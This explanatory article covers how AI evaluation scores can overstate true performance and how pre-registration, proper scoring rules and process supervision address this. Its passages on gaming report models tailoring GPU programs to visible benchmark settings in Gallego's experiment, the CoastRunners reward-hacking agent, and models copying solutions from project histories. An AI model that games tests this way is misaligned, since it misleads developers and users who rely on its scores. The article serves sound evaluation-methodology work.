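# Pre-registration, proper scoring rules and process supervision in AI evaluation

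## Why a measured score can differ from true performance

AI evaluation tests what artificial intelligence systems can do and how reliably they do it. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a system, and buyers use them to choose between products. A test score can overstate a system's ability for several unrelated reasons, and three methods each address one of them. Pre-registration fixes the test and its analysis before anyone has seen a result. Proper scoring rules are formulas that give a model its best expected score when it reports its confidence honestly. Process supervision grades the steps of an answer as well as the answer itself.

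Most of the systems under test are language models, which Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes as machine learning systems optimised to predict the next word in a sequence. When trained with enough text and computing power, they can also answer questions and write programs. An agent is a language model that can use tools to run commands and edit files over many steps.

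The usual test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) adds a third element to this definition, the ability that the tasks and the marking rule stand for. In GSM8K, for example, the tasks are grade-school word problems, a program marks the answers by exact match, and the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning.

Many models also go through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task and receives a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that highly rewarded behaviour becomes more common. The reward is a kind of score, and it can differ from true performance for the same reasons.

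Measured performance is the score a system receives on a particular test under a particular set-up. True performance is how well the system does on the whole range of tasks the test's makers wanted the test to represent, judged by the standard of success they intended. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, makes a similar distinction between benchmark accuracy, on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy, on the wider set of similar questions. True performance is a stricter notion than generalized accuracy because it also depends on whether the marking is right.

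### A coding agent that passes 60 of 100 tasks

In an invented example, a coding agent receives 100 bug reports, and automatic tests accept its repairs on 60 of them. The team running the evaluation tried five versions of the instructions and reported the best result. If the team had chosen the instructions beforehand, the agent would have passed 56. On five of those 56 tasks, the bug report allowed two readings and the agent guessed the right one. On another six, the tests hardly checked the repair, and the agent submitted code that passed them but left the bug in place. That leaves 45 tasks on which the agent fixed the bug without guessing.

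Whether to subtract lucky guesses from the total depends on what counts as success. A user who can easily check the code may be willing to count them, but one who has to trust the agent can't, because the agent presents its wrong guesses as confidently as its right ones.

Some of the 40 failures may also be good repairs that a faulty test rejected, so the score can also be too low. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of its tasks that one of the company's models had not solved consistently. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that required details the bug report never mentioned.

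### Where the gap comes from

Part of any gap between a measured score and true performance is due to chance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. If each answer is simply right or wrong, the standard error of the score is √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the share correct and n is the number of questions. A score of 60 out of 100 has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or about 4.9 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 50% to 70%. Even this interval may be too narrow, since *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that intervals computed this way are unreliable on small datasets and advises against them below a few hundred questions. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16%.

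Sampling noise raises scores as often as it lowers them, and it shrinks as the test grows. Quadrupling the number of tasks halves the standard error. Noise can bias the published score, however, when someone chooses which result to publish. A specification is one complete set of choices for running a test (model version, prompt, sampling settings, answer parsing, metric). An evaluator who tries several specifications and publishes the best score will tend to publish one that noise has raised.

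The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the leaderboard's operators let a few companies test many variants in private and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard. They disclose this and also submitted private variants of their own to measure how much the practice raises scores.

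Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers leak into a model's training data. OpenAI compares it to showing students an exam beforehand. They may not memorise the answers, but they will do better than students who never saw it. When OpenAI checked SWE-bench Verified, every leading model it tested could reproduce the original human-written fix or word-for-word details of the problem for at least some tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's later release notes. Contamination can happen without bad faith because the projects are public and developers train on public code.

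A score also depends on the marking scheme. Many tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either an error or an "I don't know", so guessing never lowers the score. A model that has no idea about 20 four-option questions gains five points on average by guessing at all of them, while a model that answers "I don't know" gains none. The total also does not show how many confident errors the model made, which may matter more to a user than the five points.

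A model can also reach an accepted answer by an invalid route. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, are broken. Most of the faults would make a model look worse than it is, but some tests check so little that an incomplete fix passes. Human reviewers identified this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and a review led by AI agents did so in 4.1%. Both figures could be too low, because both reviews covered only tasks that an automatic filter had flagged.

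*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an earlier audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, found that lenient tests were the most common problem. One task asks for a change that lets people register on a website with an invitation token and no email address. Both of its tests supply an email address, so code that still requires one can pass. Models can also pass without solving the task themselves. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, dropped the benchmark from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' change histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

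Finally, the tasks may not represent the ability in question, even if the marking is fair. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that students sit without calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score is poor evidence of performance on problems with large numbers, where language models struggle. At least 27% of the benchmarks they reviewed took some or all of their items from readily available datasets. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

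### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern is likely to break down once someone uses it to guide monetary policy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, thinks the social scientist Donald Campbell probably noticed the problem first.

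Simple arithmetic explains part of Goodhart's law. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) writes the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between the two. Picking the candidate with the highest M means picking partly for a high G and partly for a high ξ. If G and ξ are independent and follow normal distributions with the same spread, then on average half of the winner's lead over the field is discrepancy. Picking from a larger field therefore widens the gap between the winner's score and its true performance, although the winner is still better than average. The gap is a more serious problem when extreme values are more common in ξ than in G. If the tails of ξ are heavy enough, M and G become negatively correlated among the top scorers, so a higher score in that group tends to go with worse true performance.

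Pressure can also change the candidates themselves. Manheim points out that students who sit at the front of a class tend to get better grades, but a teacher who moves the weakest students forward will probably destroy the pattern. If the teacher announces that seat position counts towards the grade, students will compete for seats, and grades will become a less accurate measure of learning.

In 2022 OpenAI described the same problem in training. Its researchers wanted helpful and accurate answers, which are expensive to have people judge, so they trained a second model to predict human preferences and used its predictions as the reward. In tasks such as summarising text, true quality typically began to fall once reinforcement learning had moved the model about 10 nats from its starting point. Nats here measure how far the spread of the model's answers has shifted. Picking the answer the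 second model rates highest out of about 60,000 produces a shift of roughly the same size.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) set aside a further possibility, that a model might actively manipulate the measure, because models at the time were too weak to do so. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, shows how much has changed since. Three leading models wrote small programs for graphics chips, with explicit instructions that the programs must work for any configuration. A program replaced the current best if it ran faster on a few visible configurations. At the end, Gallego timed the winner once on a configuration not used in the search.

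Of 53 winning programs that beat the starting program on the visible settings, 16 brought no real gain on the hidden one. In three runs that Gallego traced step by step, the two scores moved together until the model tailored the program to the visible settings. Usually it added a branch, which is code that runs only when it detects those settings, but in one run it rewrote a shared routine in a way that helped only on those settings. After that, the visible score kept rising, while on the hidden setting the program either scored below the starting program or gave wrong results. One program ran 8.14 times as fast as the original on the visible settings and 0.90 times as fast on the hidden one.

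The share of 16 in 53 is a rough guide to how common gaming was. The 16 include two cases where the hardware allowed no further speedup, and they leave out four programs that passed the hidden check only because the task description had disclosed the hidden setting and the model wrote a special branch for it. Gallego concludes that selection alone produces the behaviour, without intent. That may be right, though one model wrote that it was specialising the program for "the benchmark case".

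### Who games a test

Gaming here means raising a score without raising true performance, whether or not anyone intends it. An evaluator can do this without changing the model, by choosing what to run, when to stop and which score to report.

Developers have more options because they control the training. They can train on test questions or tune a model to the tastes of the people who rate it. They can even build a system that detects when it is being tested, as Volkswagen did with software that changed how its diesel engines ran during emissions checks. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, uses that scandal as its model for deliberate gaming by AI companies. Much of what developers do is probably less deliberate. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) tested speech recognition systems and found that many of the top scorers on two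 public benchmarks tend to reproduce the benchmark's transcript even where the audio contradicts it. Ordinary training towards a benchmark could produce this behaviour without anyone intending it.

The model itself is the third party that can make a score differ from true performance. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) retells the standard example, in which an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to circle endlessly, collecting rewards at checkpoints, and never finished the race. Researchers call this reward hacking. The programs in Gallego's experiment and agents that cheat during tests are other examples.

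One organisation often has two of these roles. Meta developed the models it entered in Chatbot Arena, and it also acted as an evaluator by choosing which score to publish. The distinction still matters because a remedy that constrains people does not affect how a model behaves during a task.

### Which method acts on which cause

Pre-registration addresses the selection of results. If the team with the coding agent had recorded its instructions and analysis before the first run, it could not have presented the best of five attempts as the planned one, and its score would not have included the four extra passes. Lucky guesses and faulty tests would still have affected the score.

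Proper scoring rules discourage misreported confidence. The agent would have to attach a probability to each repair, and on the ambiguous reports an honest figure would be near 50%. Claiming 95% would lower its expected score. Cautious language is no substitute for a stated probability. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) observes that a model may write "I may be wrong" and still be poorly calibrated, meaning its confidence does not match how often it is right.

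Process supervision helps graders detect invalid routes. A grader who reads the agent's steps may notice the six repairs that left the bug in place, which can't be detected from the test result alone. Reading the steps can occasionally expose contamination too, as it did with `edit_only`, but the leaked question still can't be used as an unseen one.

Noise and contamination mostly need other remedies. Testing on more tasks reduces noise, and evaluators can limit contamination by keeping the questions private. In July 2026, NIST announced a programme it is building on this principle. Outside researchers contribute original datasets, and the agency tests models on them without showing developers the data.

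None of the three methods makes an unrepresentative test representative. Suppose the 100 bug reports all come from tidy Python libraries, but the buyer wants an agent to maintain a bank's thirty-year-old payment system. Even if the team pre-registers the evaluation, scores the agent's confidence with a proper scoring rule and checks every step, the result will still measure only the agent's performance on tidy Python libraries. To make a test representative, Bean and colleagues recommend defining the full range of tasks first and then sampling from it, either at random or in proportion to its parts. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks in their review were built this way.

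## How selective reporting inflates scores and how pre-registration limits it

The best of several scores tends to overstate true performance, and the overstatement grows with the noise in each score and the number of scores to choose from. Suppose a model would answer 70% of all questions of a certain kind correctly. On a test of 500 such questions, the standard error of its score is about 2 percentage points. Now suppose an evaluator writes 20 equally good versions of the prompt, each version's score is an independent draw around 70%, and the evaluator publishes only the highest.

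The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the published score will be about 73.8%, almost 4 points too high. Much of this inflation comes from the first few tries. The best of two is on average 1.2 points too high, the best of five 2.4 and the best of ten 3.2, while going from 20 versions to 50 adds less than another point. The error bar doesn't account for this selection. A 95% confidence interval lies wholly above the true value about 2.5% of the time for a single planned run, but about 40% of the time for the best of 20.

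The errors of real prompt versions are correlated because every version answers the same 500 questions. If the sample contains unusually many easy questions, all 20 scores rise together, so picking the highest exploits only the part of the error that differs between versions. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.75 it halves to 1.9 points, and it disappears if all the versions get the same questions right. In the earlier example, choosing the best of five sets of instructions gained the coding agent four passes out of 100, whereas the expected gain with independent errors would have been nearly six.

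All this assumes that the prompts are equally good. If some are better, the winner is probably one of them, and part of its lead is real.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The dispute over Chatbot Arena is largely about how much of a winner's lead is luck. The leaderboard converts visitors' votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each system's strength from its wins and losses, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta and ten from Google on the main leaderboard, plus another 16 from Meta on the image leaderboard. They found none from academic labs.

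To measure the effect of chance alone, *The Leaderboard Illusion* entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, in LMArena twice under different names without telling the operators that the entries were identical. The entries were rated 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the difference is ordinary statistical noise because the confidence intervals overlap. That is correct, but a provider that keeps the higher of two ratings exploits this noise. The intervals reached roughly 20 points either side. If they are 95% intervals, the standard error was about 10 points, and the highest-rated of 27 equally good variants with independent errors would be rated about 20 points too high.

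Singh and colleagues' own simulation produced larger gains, but their paper reports them inconsistently. The summary of findings gives about 100 points from ten variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20 variants. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators object that the simulation amounts to drawing scores from a bell curve, so the gain depends entirely on how wide a curve the researchers chose. Singh and colleagues, however, say that they simulated contests and fitted the Bradley–Terry model to them. The operators ran their own simulation of identical entries, starting from real votes, and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes. The 20-point estimate given earlier is probably higher because it rests on noisier ratings.

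The note also argues that a provider does nothing wrong by using the leaderboard to find its best model, since benchmarks are meant to help people choose. This is a fair point about variants that really differ. When Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, the ratings were 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. Some of that gap may well reflect a real difference in how much visitors like the answers, and to that extent a provider that released the better version would be giving users answers they prefer.

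The operators' main defence is that a released model keeps collecting votes, so a lucky start matters less over time. LMArena promised that if a provider had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, labels any model tested anonymously before release "preliminary" until it has enough fresh votes. But if the old votes stay in the calculation, adding 2,000 fresh votes to 2,000 old ones only halves the bias.

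Even with fresh votes, readers still don't see the losing variants. Under the same policy, providers may test many variants and withdraw an unreleased model before its rating has settled, and Arena gives them the results privately. A test of a public model, by contrast, runs to the end once it has begun. In their first public reply to the paper, Arena's operators said that they publish a score only for the model a company releases. The software developer Simon Willison found this disappointing, because a company can decide which model to release after seeing all the scores. Singh and colleagues want the leaderboard to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit each provider to, for example, three variants at a time. Readers could then see how many variants a provider had tried and discount its rating accordingly.

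### The choices open to an evaluator

A company on Chatbot Arena mostly varies the model, but an evaluator who runs the whole test can vary much more. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, lists about thirty of these choices. The evaluator chooses which model and version to test, how much randomness to allow in its answers, and how many words or steps it may use. For an agent, the evaluator also chooses the tools, the memory and the wording of the standing instructions. The list also covers the prompts, including any worked examples and the order of their parts, as well as the tasks and how often to run each.

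Once the models have answered, the evaluator still has to decide how a program will extract each answer from a paragraph of text, whether a refusal counts as an error, and when to retry a failed request. They also choose a metric, a way of averaging over runs, a statistical test and a rule for outliers. Finally, they decide which models and conditions to report, and whether to mention the pilot runs.

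Vaccaro writes about behavioural experiments, in which researchers give a model an economic game or a moral dilemma, much as psychologists would with a volunteer. In Vaccaro's view, ordinary benchmarks leave less room for selective reporting because their questions and metrics are fixed. Benchmarks for agents are probably somewhere in between, since the evaluator often sets the tools, time limits and budgets.

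Psychologists call such choices questionable research practices when they bias a result without amounting to fraud. In machine learning, many of these practices distort comparisons with other systems. A team may spend weeks tuning its own system and an afternoon on the rival, choose a weak rival, or report only the part of a benchmark on which its system wins. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, points out that companies have a strong incentive to do this when they evaluate their own products. It adds that some of the largest developers say very little in recent reports about why they chose the benchmarks they included, or whether they ran others and left them out.

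Selective reporting can inflate scores without anyone intending it. Suppose an evaluator sees a disappointing score, looks through the transcripts and finds that the answer-extracting program missed some correct answers written in bold. The evaluator is right to fix the program, but if the first score had been pleasing, they might never have looked, and might have missed an error that inflated it. The evaluator publishes only one version of the analysis, which seems reasonable even though it depended on the result. Statisticians call this the garden of forking paths.

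Vaccaro ran a simulation to show how much a researcher's choices can change the results of a study on anchoring, the well-documented tendency of people to shift their estimates towards a number they have just seen. Vaccaro combined nine models with three system prompts, three distances for the anchor, three ways of presenting it, five estimation questions and two rules for outliers, which makes 2,430 specifications. Each gave an anchoring index, where 0 means no effect and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The results ranged from below 0, meaning that the estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could pick three models from different companies that all show human-like anchoring and present them as evidence that the finding generalises.

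The simulation is better evidence of what someone could publish than of how badly a typical study misleads. Each specification used only one of the five questions, whereas a real study would probably average over several. The highest and lowest of 2,430 noisy estimates will be far apart anyway. Vaccaro calls the exercise illustrative and takes no position on whether language models anchor.

Readers can seldom detect such a search afterwards. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim et al., 2026) analysed about 102,000 published results and found that 96.5% of model-benchmark-metric combinations lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so readers had no independent score to compare it with.

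### A registration, item by item

A pre-registration commits the evaluator to these choices in a time-stamped record. Suppose a team wants to claim that a model answers more than 65% of pharmacy questions correctly, and has 500 questions to test it on. Most of the items below come from Vaccaro's template.

The team states its question at the start of the record and labels the analysis confirmatory, meaning that it tests a claim fixed in advance. Without this record, the team could miss its 65%, notice that the model did well on children's doses, and write the report as if children's doses had been the subject all along. Researchers call this HARKing, for "hypothesizing after results are known". The team may still report the finding about children, but as exploratory, meaning a pattern in the data that still needs a separate test.

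The team next states the exact model version, such as `gpt-4-0125-preview` rather than "GPT-4", and the date of access, because a company may change a model's behaviour without changing its name. Naming the version in advance stops the team from trying three versions and reporting the best. The team also includes the prompts word for word, with any system message and worked examples. A summary isn't enough, because small changes in wording or format can shift the answers, so the team could still carry out the search through 20 versions described above.

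The sampling settings include the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is, and the random seeds, where the provider allows them. The team also states the limits on length, time and retries. With these fixed, it can't keep rerunning the test with new seeds until it gets a good score, or quietly give the model it favours more generous limits in a comparison.

Even seemingly minor rules for parsing and exclusion can determine the outcome. Suppose the model answers 340 of the 500 questions correctly and refuses 20. If refusals count as errors, the score is 68.0%, with a 95% interval that starts at about 63.9%. If the team drops them, the score is 340 out of 480, or 70.8%, and the interval starts at about 66.8%. Only the second treatment supports the team's claim, though there are decent arguments for both. The team therefore has to commit to one in the registration,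 before anyone knows how many refusals there will be.

A team should register its metric in advance, because the choice of metric can change how good a model looks. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to predict how widely social media posts would spread. A model that predicted whether a post would receive at least ten re-posts was right almost 100% of the time, mainly because so few posts do. With the same data, a model that predicted the number of re-posts explained about 35% of the variation. A researcher who had tried both might well have published only the first result. If another language model marks the answers, the team should also register that model's version and its marking instructions.

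A fixed sample size, here 500 questions with one run each, prevents the team from stopping as soon as it is ahead or adding questions when it is behind. Vaccaro does allow a design to change during the study if the plan includes the rule for changing it. A team may, for example, commit to using harder questions from a reserve set if accuracy in the pilot exceeds 90%. The decision rule specifies what result would support the claim. Our team might require the whole 95% interval to lie above 65%, so that it can't settle for a score of 66% afterwards. If it wants to show that the result holds across several prompts or models, it lists them all beforehand and reports the result for each.

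Unlike the other items, the pilot history discloses selection that has already happened. The team states how many prompts it tried, on which models, and whether the results shaped its claim. A reader who knows there were 15 prompts can apply the arithmetic above. The choice of pilot questions also matters. If the team picked the winning prompt on the same 500 questions, registering that prompt and running it again doesn't undo the selection, because part of its lead came from how its wording happened to suit those questions, and it will have the same advantage on the second run.

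The team then files the plan in a public registry that stamps it with a date, and declares that it has not begun collecting data. The stamp prevents anyone from changing the plan later without leaving a trace. It doesn't prove that the declaration is true, since a team could run the whole experiment in a few hours and then register it. Vaccaro accepts this limitation and relies on the damage that a discovered lie would do to a researcher's reputation. Registering the plan before the model is available would be a stronger safeguard.

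Finally, the report lists every departure from the plan and the reason for it. If the answer-extracting program missed correct answers, the team fixes it and discloses the fix, preferably giving the scores with and without it.

### Three templates

Hofman and colleagues wrote their 2023 template for researchers who train a predictive model themselves, so registration takes place in two stages. Before training, the researcher records the question, the outcome to predict, the data, the metric and the methods to compare against. Before the final test, the researcher adds details of the finished model and any changes of plan. The two later templates can also be used for systems that someone else built.

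| | Hofman and colleagues | PREP-Eval | Vaccaro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Predictive models that the researcher trains | Evaluations of any AI system | Behavioural experiments with AI agents |
| Time of registration | Before training, and again before the test | After planning, before data collection | Before data collection, in stages if necessary |
| Main contents | Outcome, data, metric, baselines; then method, seed and settings | Goals, success criteria, evaluation method, analysis, project plan | Model version, verbatim prompts, sampling settings, exclusions, tests |
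| Earlier looks at the data | Asks whether the researcher has accessed the test data | Pilots come after registration, with changes documented | Asks for the full pilot history |
| Changes of plan | Declared before the test | Explained in the final report | Allowed if disclosed and justified |

Hofman and colleagues' question about access to the test data has become harder to answer. A researcher who trained a small model on a survey could answer it, but someone testing a commercial language model usually can't, because only the developer knows what was in the training data.

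PREP-Eval is the broadest of the three and is designed particularly for small and medium-sized teams. Carro and colleagues' outline of the protocol, *PREP-Eval v1.0*, has six phases, from setting goals to reviewing the whole project. The team registers its plan at the end of the third phase, and after that it has more freedom than the other two allow. The fifth phase begins with a first look at the data, and if the team notices unexpected patterns, it may adjust its analysis plan before carrying it out. Carro and colleagues describe the plan as "not carved in stone, but pre-registered". This flexibility is sensible for a company choosing a customer-service bot, which mainly needs a well-planned test. It is rather loose for a disputed claim about a leading model, because sceptical readers will worry about adjustments made after looking at the data. The credibility of the result then depends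 on how honestly the team explains its deviations at the end.

Vaccaro's template is the most specific about language models, so it blocks the most routes to selective reporting. It seems the best starting point of the three for a result that others will rely on, though it would be tedious for a routine internal test. An evaluator comparing several systems could usefully add Hofman and colleagues' entry for baselines, to show that the comparison was fair to the competing systems.

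### Official guidance

Government guidance goes partway toward pre-registration. In January 2026, NIST published a draft for public comment, AI 800-2, on how to run automated benchmarks of language models. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes voluntary practices in three parts: defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. Defining objectives comes before testing, but the announcement does not mention pre-registration or a time-stamped plan.

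*Best Practice* (July 2026) builds on the NIST draft and is more explicit. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, and is written for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests. It uses the word "pre-registration" only in the glossary, where pre-registration is described as "best practice". Under that definition, evaluators should document, review and approve their experiments before they start setting up the model for testing, but they don't have to file the plan publicly.

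The main text does ask for several of the same things under other names. Evaluators must specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run a test. They should record which settings they tried and discarded, and why they chose the final ones, which amounts to a pilot history. Most usefully, they should split the questions into three sets: a handful for exploring, typically 70–80% for tuning the prompts and settings, and 20–30% left untouched until the final run.

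This division removes the inflation from picking the best of 20. The evaluator can try as many prompts as it likes on the tuning questions, and the winner's score on the untouched questions is no more likely to be too high than too low. But that score is less precise because it rests on fewer questions. On a 500-question test, holding out 20–30% leaves 100 to 150 questions for the final score, and the standard error rises from about 2 points to around 4. The document describes the percentages as a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with a small test may prefer to register one prompt and use all 500 questions. The division also works only if the evaluator runs the final set once. An outsider can check this only if the evaluator had to declare the final run before making it.

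## Registering a test before the model or the result exists

A time stamp is more convincing when the data take time to collect. A psychologist who files a plan in March and recruits volunteers in April can't have seen the results beforehand, but an evaluator can test a released language model in secret before filing.

Some researchers protect the plan itself more strongly. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) keeps its predictions, prompts, pass criteria and judging scripts in one file and records the file's SHA-256 hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. This prevents unnoticed edits, but it can't show what the researchers tried before they wrote the file. *Do Embedding-Map Distances Guide LLM Ideation?* (2026) includes an unusually frank appendix, which states that the researchers' own computers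 set the time stamps and lists the trial calls they made before each registered run. In one study they made six such calls under the final protocol and kept the outputs in the data. Readers can't tell whether such a list is complete.

An evaluator can remove much of this doubt by registering before the model, its score or the test questions exist.

### Waiting for the next model

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose registering a test before the model exists. They are concerned with research that uses a language model as a measuring instrument, for example to sort documents into categories before a statistical test. P-hacking means trying one analysis after another until such a test gives a significant result, and with a language model, rewording the prompt may be enough. The proposal is also relevant to AI evaluation,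 because the same kind of search can raise a benchmark score and many benchmarks use a language model to mark the answers.

In this protocol, the researcher first settles the procedure on current models and may tune it freely, because nothing from that stage counts as confirmation. The researcher then registers the procedure with a rule for which future models are eligible, waits, and runs the registered analysis on the first eligible model to come out.

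A vague eligibility rule would let the researcher skip an inconvenient release. Thomas and colleagues therefore want a rule precise enough for an outsider to decide whether any new model qualifies. They suggest naming the model families, setting limits on features such as price or benchmark score, and deciding in advance what to do if a new family appears. Their own registration, filed on 25 March 2026, accepted general-purpose chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that were added after the time stamp to OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. It excluded small and special-purpose versions, and any model that gave unusable answers to more than half the items.

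Thomas and colleagues tested the protocol on tasks where any positive finding would be false. In one, a model labels 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020 as written by a human or by AI. Chatbots were not yet widely available, so the true share of AI-written reviews should be zero. They counted a false result whenever a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written.

In the other task, the model reads 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and decides which day had fewer calories. Nobody had tried to change these people's diets between the two days. The second day had fewer calories in 50% of the 9,161 pairs in the full dataset and in 49% of the sample. A researcher who wanted to show that a diet programme worked would want the model to pick the second day more often. Here the threshold for a false result was 53%.

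Thomas and colleagues ran each task in 11 configurations on 20 models. The plainest configuration contained only the question. Another added a hint at the desired answer, that people may have switched to healthier food on the second day, and a third included a description of the diet programme as promising. The others added worked examples, changed the randomness of the answers or sent ten items at once. Whenever a configuration gave a false result on one model, the researchers checked whether it did so again on the next model released. The false result did not recur in 17 of 23 cases (74%) for the reviews and 32 of 44 (73%) for the diaries.

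Fourteen of the models came out before the registration and six after it. The first eligible one was xAI's Grok 4.20, released on 31 March. Seven configurations had given false results on OpenAI's GPT 5.4, the last model released before the registration, and six of them did not do so on Grok 4.20. GPT 5.4 was so new that it was missing from the registered list of pilot models, so using it for this comparison departed from the plan. That probably didn't make the result look better, because none of the five configurations that had given false results on GPT 5.3 Chat, the release before GPT 5.4, did so again on Grok 4.20.

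A dishonest researcher would choose carefully which configuration to register, so Thomas and colleagues tried picking the one with the highest false rate on the latest model, and the one that had worked on the most models so far. With either strategy, at least 60% of the false results still failed to recur. Within a single company's models, the figure was at least 50%, although some of these groups were very small.

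To check whether the protocol also made real findings disappear, the researchers resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower in 55% to 95% of pairs. An effect that appeared on one model appeared on the next about as often as it did when they reran the same model on resampled diaries.

Registering a test before the model exists means waiting for the next model. Someone who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited 14.5 days on average, with a median of 10.3. The longest gap between models was seven weeks, over the winter.

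### How much of the protection is chance

For the diaries, the results provide very little evidence that a trick which works on one model seldom works on the next. A fair coin tossed 100 times lands heads at least 53 times in about 31% of attempts, so if all 44 false results had been luck, about 69% of them would have failed to recur, which is close to the observed 73%.

The coin is only a rough comparison, because the models' answers reflect some knowledge of calories and all the models were tested on the same 100 pairs. Counting the usable results in Thomas and colleagues' published table gives a better comparison.

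| | Diaries | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Results that reach the threshold | 44 of 184 (24%) | 23 of 197 (12%) |
| Next model reaches it after a false result | 12 of 44 (27%) | 6 of 23 (26%) |
| Next model reaches it after no false result | 31 of 129 (24%) | 16 of 163 (10%) |

For the diaries, the fact that a configuration has just "worked" barely predicts whether it will work on the next model. Most of the 44 false results therefore look like noise, and the protocol had little manipulation to block. Thomas and colleagues chose the low threshold so that they could detect a small shift with a sample of 100. They note that a conventional one-sided test at the 5% level would require 59%. Only two of the 184 results reach that, whereas coin-tossing would produce about eight.

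The reviews give some evidence that tricks carry over from one model to the next. About 26% of false results recurred on the next model, more than twice the roughly 10% expected if nothing had carried over. Four of the six repeats came from prompts that sent ten reviews at once, across three successive models from Google and Anthropic. These numbers are small, so the difference may not hold up in a larger sample.

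Grok 4.20 was not especially resistant to false results either. Two of the five diary configurations that had produced no false results on GPT 5.4 each produced one on Grok 4.20.

The better argument for the protocol is that it stops researchers from trying configurations until one works. A researcher who could try all 11 configurations on the current model would have found at least one false diary result on 15 of the 18 models that gave usable answers. A researcher who had registered a successful configuration and got a single try on the next model would have repeated the false result 27% of the time. With a conventional threshold, the chance of a lucky repeat would be about 5% or less. Thomas and colleagues argue that simply waiting for a newer model without registering anything is not enough, since four of the six models released after their registration still gave at least one false result.

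A single run of the chosen prompt on 100 fresh diaries would protect against luck just as well as a run on the next model, but using the next model lets outsiders see that the researcher had no chance to see the results first. Neither approach protects against a bias that most models share. If a prompt describes polished prose as a sign of AI, and the next model shares that bias, the registered run will confirm the false result.

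A researcher could also file 11 registrations, one for each configuration, and publish only the one that succeeds. Registries make this harder. According to the research-methods blog Data Colada, the registry AsPredicted flags plans that are too similar and links plans for similar studies filed within days of each other. A researcher who spread the plans over several registries might still go undetected.

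The protocol is also unsuited to claims about one particular model. A hospital that wants to know whether its current chatbot gives safe doses can't find out by testing the chatbot's successor. And an unreleased model may already exist when the test is registered. Grok 4.20 came out six days after the registration, so people at xAI could presumably already use it. A developer testing its own model would have to register its test much earlier.

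### Predicting a score before training ends

Developers can make such a commitment by recording a prediction of a model's score while the model is still in training. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early example using HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. OpenAI extrapolated from smaller models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and registered its predictions before training finished, using only information available before training began.

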